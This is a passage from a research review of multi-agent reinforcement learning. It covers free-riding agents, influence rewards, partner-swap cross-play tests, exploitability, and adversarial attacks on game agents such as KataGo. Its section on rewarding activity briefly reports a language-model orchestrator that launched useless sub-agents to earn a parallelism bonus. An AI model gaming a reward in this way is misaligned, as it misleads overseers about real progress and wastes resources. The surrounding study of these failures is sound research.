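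Some changes to the environment require more than one agent. If a box moves only when two robots push it, a robot that pushes alone has no effect and earns no reward. Liu and colleagues therefore use two extra rewards, one for the effect of an agent's own action (individual diligence) and one for the effect of the team's joint action (collaborative diligence).

LAIES achieved the best results of its time on versions of two standard benchmarks that reward only the outcome: the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a small squad fights an enemy squad, and Google Research Football. Later comparisons are more mixed. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) found that LAIES was the best baseline without a language model on sparse-reward StarCraft, but the paper's own method, which uses a language model, did better. LAIES also requires a person to decide which features of the state count as external.

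Choosing the right features isn't always enough. Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested LAIES on a task where two agents had to push the same one of two boxes to a wall. LAIES failed even though it used the external features that mattered. Their own method succeeded by giving agents a larger reward for influencing parts of the state that rarely change, and a still larger one when the agents had recently been affecting the same part. The problem in this task was therefore that the agents scattered their efforts. Park and colleagues tuned their own method and ran the others from the original code, which may have widened the gap, but tuning is unlikely to explain a complete failure on such a small task.

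These experiments support using influence rewards to help agents find a first win. They are weaker evidence that these rewards reduce laziness, since agents that were never idle could also win more often by exploring better.

### Withholding the reward

Another approach is to stop rewarding agents for what their teammates did. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) multiplies the team reward for each agent by 1 if the agent's observations helped cause it and by 0 if they didn't, before the agent learns from it.

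In one task, four agents hunt two animals on a grid. A capture takes at least two agents, and all four normally receive 5 points for it. Under the new rule, only agents that had an animal in view just before the capture receive the points. In another task, four agents cut down trees, each of which needs between one and four agents at once. Ordinary independent learners did badly on this task, but with the rule they eventually matched QMIX, a successor to value decomposition that combines the agents' values more flexibly.

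The researchers wrote those rules by hand for each task. They also trained a program to infer the factors from recordings of successful episodes, and used it on versions of the tasks with fewer rewards. In a five-against-five StarCraft battle, only two of the ordinary independent learners ever fired, while the other three roamed. With the learned factors, all five fired. Counting what each agent did gives unusually direct evidence of idleness.

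The causal claim is weaker, because the method uses the economist Clive Granger's definition, in which one series causes another if its past improves predictions of the other. An agent with a good view of the hunt can predict a capture very well without helping. The handwritten rule has the same flaw. It rewards any agent that can see the animal, and gives nothing to an agent that drove the animal towards its teammates and then lost sight of it.

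The program's accuracy is also hard to interpret. It agreed with the handwritten rules in 68% of cases in the hunt, 67% with the trees, and 95% and 87% in two StarCraft battles. In nearly all its mistakes, it credited an agent that the rules did not, which happened in 29% of cases in the hunt. A program that credited every agent would make only mistakes of that kind. Pina and colleagues reply that undeserved credit does little harm, because the agent then learns as an ordinary independent learner would. That is a fair defence of the training method, but a detector of lazy agents has to catch them, and the published accuracies don't measure the share of lazy agents that the program caught.

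### Help that nobody sees

Teammates cannot see some of the contributions an agent makes. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards study a small grid world in which two agents each have a locked door but share a single key. An agent earns a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and both agents earn another 1 once both doors are open. To earn the shared reward, an agent has to use the key and then put it down for the other, who cannot tell whether anyone left it there on purpose.

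The researchers tested nine algorithms, including value decomposition, QMIX and MAPPO. All nine ended up opening both doors less often than random agents. Some learned to open their own doors but then kept the key, which random agents sometimes drop. The value-decomposition methods stopped earning even the individual rewards. The researchers suspect that these methods' shared updates obscured the useful signal with noise from agents that had earned nothing.

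Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help. When the agents were told their own last action, a plain policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly towards actions that led to more reward, did better, but COMA, QMIX and MAPPO still failed. This information may have helped because an agent with no record of having dropped the key can't connect that action with the much later reward.

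Even the successful agents were erratic from run to run. Malenfant and Richards attributed this to the partner's changing policy, which affects the joint reward, and added a correction to the learning rule. The most stable version substitutes the agent's own policy for its partner's, on the assumption that both should end up behaving alike. This version also requires knowing which part of the reward is individual and which is collective. The substitution is convenient for two agents that learn together, but there is no reason to expect an unfamiliar partner to behave like the agent.

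The key also makes it hard to tell which agent is at fault. If the first agent never puts the key down, the second has nothing useful to do, and an observer counting opened doors would call the second agent lazy. If the first agent does put the key down, it should then leave the key alone, so it looks idle even though it has helped.

### When activity becomes the goal

Rewarding agents for being active encourages pointless activity, as with the cook who carries the same onion back and forth all day. Suppose a bowl of soup takes 20 steps to make and earns a reward of 1, while moving an onion earns an influence reward of 0.1 per step. Carrying the onion back and forth for 20 steps then earns 2, twice as much as making the soup.

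Sunehag and colleagues note that only a small class of added rewards is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Roughly speaking, when an agent leaves a state and later returns to it, any bonus it gained on the way out must be subtracted on the way back. The onion bonus does not meet this condition because it rewards the agent in both directions.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Park and colleagues found that too large an influence reward made agents pursue it at the expense of the task and destabilised training. In one StarCraft battle, their method also came to weight changes in the team's own health more heavily. Their formula measures the size of a change but not its direction, so losing health can increase the reward. This helped in that battle because the agents had been avoiding the enemy, but rewarding agents for getting hurt could easily backfire in another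 game.

According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a model coordinating a team of language models earned a bonus for running sub-agents in parallel and started some that did no useful work. Adding another reward term and a metric that separates real progress from padding reduced the problem. Researchers have also begun to use influence measures to find idle language models, as *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes.

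Influence over teammates can also be a poor measure of contribution. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that a well-known social influence reward gives an agent credit for changing what others do, whether or not anyone benefits. For example, a cook who keeps blocking the passage has a lot of influence over her partner but isn't helping.

To limit the damage, *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the influence reward only to train an exploration policy, and keeps a separate policy for the task. *MAGIC* (2026) rewards an action for changing what a teammate does later, but filters that reward according to whether the team did better than expected. The filter should prevent most rewards for blocking the passage. *MAGIC* seems the better of the two for judging contributions,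 since it ties influence to the team's success.

### The same partner throughout

Even a perfect measure of influence would not distinguish a lazy agent from a specialist. In Checkers, the agent that eats the lemons has a negative score, so a tally of points would rank it below a teammate that did nothing. Removing it would show its value, because the other agent would then have to eat the lemons and lose ten times as many points for each one. But removal doesn't always show why an agent is idle. If an agent's absence makes no difference, it may never have learned the job, or the job may need only one agent. Distinguishing these cases requires a comparison with a better-trained team, as in one-corridor Fetch.

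None of these measurements shows what would happen with a different partner. The formula for an agent's contribution uses the same partner policy, π₂, in both terms, and LAIES likewise keeps the teammates' actions fixed while varying one agent's. So in the work-or-rest game, if the partner always works, a player who would step in for a resting partner scores the same zero as one who never works.

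A large contribution can also mislead, because it may depend on the partner. In the game with ten levers, two agents that trained together earn 1 every time. If one of them pulled levers at random, they would earn 0.1 on average, so each contributes 0.9. When one of them plays with an agent from another run, the pair earns about 0.11 on average. Pulling levers at random would still earn 0.1, so the agent now contributes only about 0.01, although it is just as active as before.

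## Swapping partners between training runs

A pair of agents may score well because they are skilled or only because they are used to each other. To find out which, researchers train the pair several times from scratch and then swap partners between runs. The runs use the same game, algorithm and amount of training, and differ only in the random seed, which determines the networks' starting weights and the chance events of training. An agent's new partner has therefore had the same training as its old one, and has usually scored just as well with the partner it trained with. If the reward falls after the swap, a lack of training is unlikely to be the reason.

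### Joint policy correlation

Lanctot and colleagues arrange the results in a table called a joint policy correlation matrix. Each row is for player 1 from one training run, and each column is for player 2 from one run. Each entry is the pair's combined reward, averaged over 100 episodes. Pairs that trained together lie on the diagonal, and swapped pairs fill the rest of the table. Five runs give 5 matched pairs and 20 swapped ones.

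The average proportional loss is

loss = (D − O) / D,

where D is the mean reward of the matched pairs and O is the mean reward of the swapped pairs. A loss of 0 means that agents do as well with a stranger as with their own partner. A loss of 1, or 100%, means that swapped pairs earn nothing on average.

Dividing by D puts games with different scores on one scale, but the result depends on where the game's zero point is. In the three-action game of Forkel and colleagues, matched pairs earn 2 (D) and swapped pairs average 0 (O), so the loss is 100%. Adding 2 points to every outcome wouldn't change how anyone should play, but it would raise D to 4 and O to 2, reducing the loss to 50%. The simple version of the measure also assumes that rewards are never negative, so the loss can exceed 100% in games with penalties.

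Bad agents can also have a low loss. Two agents that pull one of ten levers at random earn about 0.1 with each other and about 0.1 with anyone else, so their loss is zero. Reading O alongside the loss is safer, because O is what an agent can expect to earn with a partner it hasn't trained with.

The method extends to larger teams, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four players and five runs give 625 possible teams, of which only 5 trained together, so Lanctot and colleagues suggest testing a sample. They also recommend a separate loss for each player when the players have different roles, because a swap may hurt one much more than another.

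### Laser tag

The main test was laser tag, played by two agents in a small grid world. Each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. It can move, turn and fire a beam of light. An agent that is hit twice is tagged, which sends it back to a starting point and earns the other agent a point. The tagged agent loses no points, so the pair's total score is the number of tags the two make in 1,000 steps.

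On the smallest map, independent learners scored 30.44 with their own partners and 20.03 after the swap. The loss is (30.44 − 20.03)/30.44, or 34.2%, even though the agents could see almost the whole map. On the two larger maps the reported losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. (The mean scores that the paper prints for the middle map give 60.7%.)

Lanctot and colleagues link the rise to partial observability, since an agent sees a smaller share of a bigger map. This makes sense because an agent that can't see its rival has to guess where the rival will appear, and in training the rival's habits are the best guide. But they tested only three maps, which also differ in their walls and starting points, so visibility may not explain the whole increase.

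Coordination matters even in a shooting game like this one, because agents lose no points for being tagged, so two that keep running into each other can both score heavily. An agent that has learned to wait where its old rival always came past may see a new rival much less often. This is a guess, as the total doesn't show where or why the swapped pairs made fewer tags.

The researchers ran the same test on two games without tagging. In gathering, agents earn a point for each apple they collect. In pathfinding, each agent earns a point when both have reached their destinations. Swapping partners lowered scores by 0.3% in gathering and 2.2% in pathfinding. According to the paper, this is presumably because these games require no coordination, so each agent's policy works independently of the other's. More recently, the driving agents in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*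 also lost almost nothing after a swap.

### Training against a mixture of earlier policies

Lanctot and colleagues' remedy is to train each agent against many versions of its partner. They call the method policy-space response oracles (PSRO), and it works in rounds:

1. Each player starts with a pool that contains one policy, which acts at random.
2. The program trains a new policy for each player. In every episode of this training, the other player uses a policy drawn from its own pool, according to a set of probabilities called a meta-strategy.
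3. The new policies join the pools. The program plays out the new combinations and records what each one earns in a payoff table.
4. The program computes new probabilities from the table and returns to step 2.

Each new policy is thus an approximate best response to a mixture of partners from earlier rounds.

If the newest policy gets all the probability, the agent again trains with a single fixed partner in each round. Equal probabilities give fictitious play, a classical method from game theory. Double oracle, another established method, takes the probabilities from an equilibrium of the payoff table. Lanctot and colleagues object that a best response to one equilibrium can overfit to it, and that the agent learns nothing about situations that the equilibrium never produces. Their own versions give every policy in the pool at least a small probability.

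PSRO is slow because each new policy starts from scratch and has to relearn basic skills. Its payoff table also grows rapidly. With ten policies for each of four players, the table has 10,000 entries. Deep Cognitive Hierarchies (DCH), a parallel form of PSRO designed to address both problems, fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at once. Level 0 acts at random. Each higher level trains against a mixture of policies from its own level and below, and periodically reloads its copies of them. DCH doesn't need the payoff table, but it only approximates PSRO because the copies are always slightly out of date.

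With ten levels, DCH cut the losses in laser tag sharply:

| Game | Independent: own partner | Independent: swapped | Loss | DCH: own partner | DCH: swapped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, large map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
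| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | below 0 |

The 8.2% for the middle map also doesn't match the printed means, which give 13.1%. Both figures are far below the loss without DCH.

With DCH, pairs trained together earned about 7% less reward on the small and large maps and 17% more on the middle one. Swapped pairs, whose agents came from different training runs, did clearly better with DCH on all three maps, and their score nearly tripled on the large one. In gathering and pathfinding, swapping partners caused almost no loss even without DCH, and adding it made results worse. Swapped pairs in pathfinding earned about 91 with DCH and 106 without it. It therefore makes sense to run the swap test first and use DCH only if the loss is large.

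Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the large map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. The figures in the table are for agents that draw from their whole pool of policies after training. When agents used only their top-level policy, the loss rose to 14.7% on the small map and 27% on the middle one but fell to 11.8% on the large one, so keeping the whole pool doesn't always help.

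### What free-riding does to the matrix

The swap test also detects agents that leave the work to their partners. Suppose several pairs learn the work-or-rest game separately, and in each run chance decides which player works and which rests. As calculated earlier, swapping partners then lowers the average shared reward by 25%, from 1 to 0.75. If the penalty for working is also counted, the pair's total falls by 31%, from 1.6 to 1.1.

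The matrix below shows the shared rewards for four such runs. Player 1 became the worker in runs 1 and 3, and player 2 did in runs 2 and 4.

| | Player 2 from run 1 (rests) | Player 2 from run 2 (works) | Player 2 from run 3 (rests) | Player 2 from run 4 (works) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run 1 (works) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 from run 2 (rests) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 from run 3 (works) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
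| Player 1 from run 4 (rests) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The scores on the diagonal are perfect, and the zeros fall wherever a resting player 1 meets a resting player 2. A third of the swapped pairs fail in this example, rather than the quarter expected on average, because the runs happened to split evenly between the two players. The same player could also have been the worker in all four runs, which happens by chance one time in eight. No swapped pair would then have failed, and the loss would have been zero even though every run had an idle player.

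More runs make that accident unlikely, but they don't help if the game makes one player more likely to become the worker. If player 1 always starts nearer the onions, it may become the worker in every run, and a swap will then always pair a worker with a rester. In a symmetric game, the researcher can avoid this by also pairing player 2s with each other.

### The checkerboard kitchen

Qu and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern of this kind in a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Two agents move around a five-by-five grid, fetch onions from two places and put them in a pot. Both can see the whole kitchen. The team gets a reward of 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in the pot. An agent loses 0.2 for each step it takes, and the penalty for a collision is 2.

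The researchers trained 30 pairs with independent PPO and 30 with SRPO, in which each agent practises with an imagined partner that performs somewhat worse than the real one. They then tested every combination over ten episodes of 128 steps. In all 30 runs of independent PPO, one agent avoided moving and collected the shared reward while its partner carried the onions. Scores collapsed when two of these idle agents met.

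Both SRPO agents carried onions. They earned more with their own partners than the independent PPO agents did, and about the same amount with agents from other runs. This suggests that the idleness was a real failure. One worker is enough in the work-or-rest game, but in this kitchen two active cooks earned more even after subtracting the penalty for their steps. Free-riding persisted at low levels of risk aversion and disappeared at higher ones, as the researchers' theory predicts.

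However, the movement penalty gives agents an incentive to free-ride. An agent that stands still for a whole episode avoids losing up to 25.6 points, more than it would receive for two delivered onions. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training very reliably produces free-riding when the game rewards it, but much weaker evidence about kitchens with no movement penalty.

Qu and colleagues also tried a form of population training, in which one agent trains against a varied pool of partners. They used Fictitious Co-Play, which fills the pool with frozen copies of agents from several stages of self-play. Their pool had 30 partners, three from each of ten self-play runs. The agent trained with this pool also learned to free-ride, and it did badly with copies of itself and with agents from other runs of the same method. The researchers attribute this to the self-play runs having all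 converged to similar policies. If most partners in the pool carry onions, resting can be a best response to the pool, just as it is to a single hard-working partner, so the pool must include enough unreliable partners to prevent free-riding.

### Tag, where moving is free

The other large test in the same paper was tag, in which two chasers pursue a runner around two obstacles. The researchers trained the runner first and then fixed its policy. Both chasers receive a reward for every catch, and there is no penalty for moving. As in the kitchen test, the researchers trained 30 pairs with each method and tested all the combinations, this time over 100 episodes each.

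Chasers trained with independent PPO did well with their own partners and much worse with chasers from other runs. SRPO chasers scored slightly lower in training, but their scores fell far less after a swap. Qu and colleagues also replaced the runner with one that the chasers had never met, and the independent PPO chasers again did much worse, which shows that they had overfitted to their opponent as well as to each other.

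The paper attributes part of the problem to free-riding here too. But a chaser avoids no private cost by standing still, so the theorem about such costs doesn't apply. If one chaser does hang back, it may have learned to do so because its clumsy early attempts got in its partner's way, as with the weaker footballer. Or the pair may have a private convention in which one chaser drives the runner and the other specializes in waiting to block its escape. The drop in score after a swap is compatible with both explanations.

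A smaller experiment used a reduced version of Hanabi, with three colours and three ranks of card. Again, the players are not penalised for effort, and they depend on a shared understanding of hints. SRPO's performance fell after a partner swap, but by less than independent PPO's. This only weakly supports the earlier argument that risk aversion does little to help with clashing conventions, because the risk aversion was set to 0.01 in Hanabi and to 10 in tag and the kitchen.

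### Favourite landmarks

A scripted partner can expose the same dependence without a second training run. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* used MADDPG, a standard multi-agent algorithm, to train three agents to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. Each agent developed a favourite landmark. In one run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes, while agents 1 and 2 each took their own favourite of the other two about three-quarters of the time.

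The researchers then replaced two of the agents with "Sheldon" agents, named after a television character who insists on his own spot. Each Sheldon agent goes straight to one fixed landmark, so the trained agent only has to take the one that is left. Agent 3 did so in 78% of episodes when its favourite landmark was free, but in only 5% and 2% when one of the other two was free. The original team of three had succeeded in 48% of episodes. The Sheldon agents were therefore easy partners when agent 3's favourite was free, and the failures came from agent 3's habit of going to that landmark.

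Favourites like these would also cause trouble when agents are swapped between runs. If each run assigned landmarks at random and every agent stuck to its own, three agents from three different runs would have three different favourites only 22% of the time.

The study tested three changes to the training:

- Ensembles give each position several agents with different starting weights, so that every agent meets a variety of partners. They raised the score with trained partners but did not close the gap with Sheldon agents.
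- A single shared network for all three agents did much worse than ordinary training with trained partners, and better with Sheldon agents.
- Shuffling the order of the agents in each episode worked best. An agent could no longer assume that, say, the second partner in its list of observations always went to the left. It then succeeded about as often with Sheldon agents as with trained ones.

The ensembles fail in a similar way to Fictitious Co-Play. Members of an ensemble learn alongside each other, so they may all divide the landmarks the same way, and an agent can be paired with many of them without encountering a different division. Shuffling breaks the link between a partner's position in the list and its behavior.

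Agents trained with shuffling also encoded information about where their partners were going. A simple linear classifier trained on the activity in an agent's network predicted another agent's final landmark with 50–70% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. The classifier did worse on the agent's raw observations, so the network had made the information easier to extract. The test was uninformative for agents trained without shuffling, because a classifier could score well by always naming the partner's favourite landmark.

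### Telling the causes apart

A loss after swapping partners shows that agents depend on the partners they trained with, but its size alone doesn't show how, and a large loss isn't evidence of laziness. The loss is 89% in the game with ten levers, where no agent is idle, while free-riding causes a loss of only 25% in the work-or-rest game.

The pattern in the matrix is a better clue, though it can also mislead. Suppose the two robots in the corridor settle on the left in runs 1 and 3 and on the right in runs 2 and 4. The first row of the matrix is then 1, 0, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 1, 0, 1. This checkerboard is more regular than the one free-riding produces, even though neither robot is lazy. With two clashing conventions, both kinds of mismatched pair fail, whereas with workers and resters, a pair of two workers still succeeds. The surest check is to watch the agents. In the kitchen, the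 main evidence for free-riding is that one agent hardly moved, and the checkerboard is only supporting evidence.

Swapped pairs can also fail because they end up in situations neither agent has practised. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that this explains most of the loss in the original *Overcooked* kitchens, which have straightforward solutions and leave little room for competing conventions. In one kitchen, ordinary agents did well with their own partners, but some swapped pairs failed completely. Agents trained on a wider range of situations scored an average of 140 after a swap, and also did better with their own partners. More practice with unusual situations would probably not have been enough if two agents had disagreed about a convention.

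The same remedy is much weaker in kitchens that demand more coordination. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for six new layouts from the *OvercookedV2* benchmark. In one, the score of ordinary self-play agents fell from 172 to 36 after a swap, while the score of agents with the wider training fell from 170 to 112. In another, the ordinary agents' score fell from 154 to −55, a loss of 136%, and the wider training only raised the swapped score to −17. Unfamiliar situations seem to account for much of the loss in the first layout but little of it in the second.

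### Shared blind spots

The agents in a swap test all come from the same algorithm and usually the same code, unlike an agent built by someone else. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether differences in code matter. They wrote 22 versions of other-play for the card game Yokai, varying details such as the type of network, the starting weights and the learning-rate schedule. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played badly even with their own partners, and trained each version with eight seeds. When swapped, agents from the same version scored 4.89 on average and agents from different versions scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This result supports swapping only seeds, although the study covers one method in one game.

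Wolski and colleagues also warn about testing too few runs. In one version, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents. If every agent plays every other, those three take part in 18 of the 28 possible pairings, so a minority of bad runs can dominate the average. The researchers instead used a method from Forkel and colleagues that counts each seed in only one swapped pairing per version. This also makes the error margins more accurate, since twenty pairings among five agents are not twenty independent results.

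Partners trained with different implementations of one algorithm still cover a narrow range. Chirra and colleagues paired Hanabi agents trained by Forkel and colleagues with two kinds of bot that play in a human style. One kind learned from records of human games, and the other follows written conventions that human players use. The bots are competent, scoring 23.80 and 21.05 out of 25 when they play with their own kind.

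| Hanabi agents | Own partner | Swapped between runs | Bots trained on human games | Bot with human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy weight | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High entropy weight | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |

The higher entropy weight nearly removes the drop in score when agents from different runs play together, but it brought no clear improvement with either kind of bot. Chirra and colleagues conclude that scoring well with agents from other runs is necessary for playing well with strangers but not sufficient. With the higher weight, agents from different runs evidently interpret each other's hints similarly. Human-style bots give hints by different rules, which the agents' training had not prepared them for.

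## Tests against outside opponents in competitive games

An agent can overfit to a rival just as it can to a teammate, and the usual score in self-play, the win rate against the other learner, won't show this. Two evenly matched players each win about half their games whether both are excellent or both are terrible. Testing them against an opponent from outside the training can distinguish these cases.

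### Territory Paint Wars

Diyansha Singh built the game in *Territory Paint Wars* to study how self-play goes wrong. Two agents, Pink and Green, move at the same time around a ten-by-ten grid and paint the tiles they step on. Instead of moving, an agent can lock the tile it is standing on, which permanently prevents its rival from repainting that tile. The agent with more tiles after 250 steps wins. In 1,000 games between two players acting at random, each side won about half, so the starting positions are fair.

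Pink and Green trained against each other with PPO, each with its own network. Singh's first version had several errors in its rewards and inputs, and after 84,000 games it won only 26.8% of its games against a random player. With the errors fixed, Pink won 73.5% of its games against the random player after 8,000 training games. After another 4,000 training games, Pink usually lost to the random player, winning only 21.6% of its games.

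Pink's win rate against Green stayed near 50% because the two adapted to each other at about the same pace. Singh calls the problem competitive overfitting.

The remedy, opponent mixing, takes one line of code. In 20% of Pink's training games, chosen by chance, a random player replaces Green. Singh ran this version with ten seeds for 12,000 games each. On average, Pink won 77.1% of its games against the random player, with results ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%.

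### Weaknesses in the evidence

The evidence for the collapse comes from a single run. The paper compares the ten runs that used mixing with this one and reports odds of less than one in ten million that the difference is due to chance. But that calculation treats the single run's 21.6% as a known constant, so it shows only that the ten runs beat that number. It doesn't show how often training without mixing collapses, which could be estimated from another ten runs without mixing.

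Singh also removed the other fixes one at a time, with a single run for each, using the seed that had given the best of the ten results. One of these runs, which kept the mixing but left the agents' inputs unscaled, is evidence against the remedy. Pink's win rate in training rose to between 97% and 100%, but it won only 12.6% of its test games against the random player, which it had faced in a fifth of its training games. Singh again blames overfitting to Green, but Pink may simply have trained badly, since it lost to an opponent it regularly trained with.

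The training reward isn't strictly zero-sum. Each agent earns 0.5 for every tile it locks, so two agents could both do well by locking tiles and leaving each other alone. That might make them poor competitors, but an agent trained with mixing and no reward for winning still beat the random player in 87.1% of games.

The biggest problem is that the remedy trains Pink against the same random player that the test uses. The 77.1% score therefore shows that Pink can remember how to beat a player it keeps meeting, but not that it can handle opponents it has never met. The experiment could have tested this by having Pink from one run play Green from the other nine.

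### Exploitability

The opponent that does best against a policy is a much harsher test than a random player. In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy's exploitability is how much more this opponent earns than the most it could earn against perfect play.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1 point and a loss −1, and a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points per round. Always playing rock would average 0 and always playing scissors −0.25, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

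NashConv extends the idea to all the players at once. It adds up what each could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay as they are:

NashConv(σ) = Σᵢ [ max over σᵢ′ of uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ].

Here σ is the players' current policies, σ₋ᵢ is everyone's policy except player i's, and uᵢ is player i's average payoff. NashConv is 0 when the policies are in equilibrium. If both players favour rock as above, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.5. If both always play rock, they draw every round and look as evenly matched as Pink and Green, but each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 2.

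A strategy that is hard to exploit can still score little against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time scores zero on average against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper wins 1 point per round. But always playing paper loses 1 point per round to someone who always plays scissors. A compromise is to play paper with probability p and otherwise choose uniformly at random. On average, this wins p points per round against the rock player and loses p to the scissors player, so raising p increases the possible loss as much as the possible gain.

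### Two goals in Leduc poker

Lanctot and colleagues found the same tension in Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker with six cards: a jack, queen and king in each of two suits. Each player puts in a chip and receives a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer reveals a shared card and the players bet again. The game is small enough to compute NashConv exactly.

The researchers compared PSRO and its parallel form, DCH, with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which learns an average of its own past best responses. PSRO and DCH got closer to equilibrium at first, but they levelled off and NFSP ended up less exploitable. But PSRO and DCH won more than NFSP against three fixed bots. One bot played at random, and the other two used a policy from a standard equilibrium-finding method stopped after 500 rounds. The researchers simplified one of those two so that it always took its most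 probable action. The unsimplified policy had a NashConv of only about 0.06 chips, so there was little to win from it.

Lanctot and colleagues suggest that PSRO and DCH learn to recognise and exploit an opponent's mistakes during play, while NFSP plays safe, but they didn't test this explanation separately. The best settings also depended on the goal. DCH was least exploitable when it spread 40% of the probability evenly over the opponents in its pool, and best at beating the bots when it spread only 10%. A developer therefore has to decide which opponents matter before tuning the agent.

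### Training an opponent to win

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a game like Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so researchers freeze an agent and train an opponent to beat it. The opponent's winnings give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, since a better opponent might win more. *Reinforcement Learning* describes such a test in the fighting game *Street Fighter*. Nearly all the agents trained with two-player methods, such as PSRO or play against a league of rivals, were harder to exploit than an agent from single-player training. But a trained exploiter eventually beat each two-player agent more than half the time.

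Ordinary self-play doesn't always do badly on these tests. *GARIP* (2026) compares it with methods that keep an agent close to a reference policy during training. Those methods helped in games where self-play cycled, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to an older one. In a game without such cycles, ordinary self-play was the hardest to exploit and beat the *GARIP* agent 59% to 40%.

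Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents specifically to beat a fixed agent. They attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finishing line while another humanoid blocks the way. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million time steps. The new blocker never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without touching it. The new blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the original, self-play-trained blocker.

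The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. Without this information, the runner won 99% of its games against the contorted blocker, although it did worse than before against the ordinary one. The attack therefore depended on the runner seeing the blocker's position. Odd behaviour alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time. The method was less effective in other games. In humanoid sumo, where falling over means losing, the opponents it produced did worse than ordinary ones against two of the three victims.

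Gleave and colleagues distinguish the robots they attacked from the overfitted agents of Lanctot and colleagues, because the robots could beat a range of normal opponents. A partner swap estimates how well an agent does on average with others like its partner, whereas an attack searches for the worst opponent it could meet, so an agent can do well after a partner swap and still lose to an attack.

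The attack makes less sense in cooperative games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that an adversary rewarded for lowering its teammate's score can simply sabotage the task, even against its own interests. SRPO's penalty on its imagined partner guards against this.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

The robots were not especially skilled at their games, so their weaknesses might have disappeared as they improved. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo and let the attackers use its network to predict its moves.

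The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the patched program, exploits a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of its games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo searched enough to play far better than any human. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power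 used to train KataGo.

The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the attacker's game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. KataGo could beat other strong players but was evidently unprepared for a simple plan that had hardly ever come up in its training.

### Defences and what they cost

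From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The old attacker then won less often, and it lost all 50 games against one newer network. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network running with more search.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences: training on ring positions, alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. All three defended programs often lost to attackers trained specifically against them. In the table's results, KataGo or its replacement searched 65,536 positions per move.

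| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo network from May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The rounds of attack and defence are much like opponent mixing. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat that attacker more than 95% of the time, and it still beat the earlier ones. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. The same attacker won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions, so the defence did make attacks harder. It protected best against opponents the defender had already played, and Singh's 77.1% is evidence only of that kind of protection.

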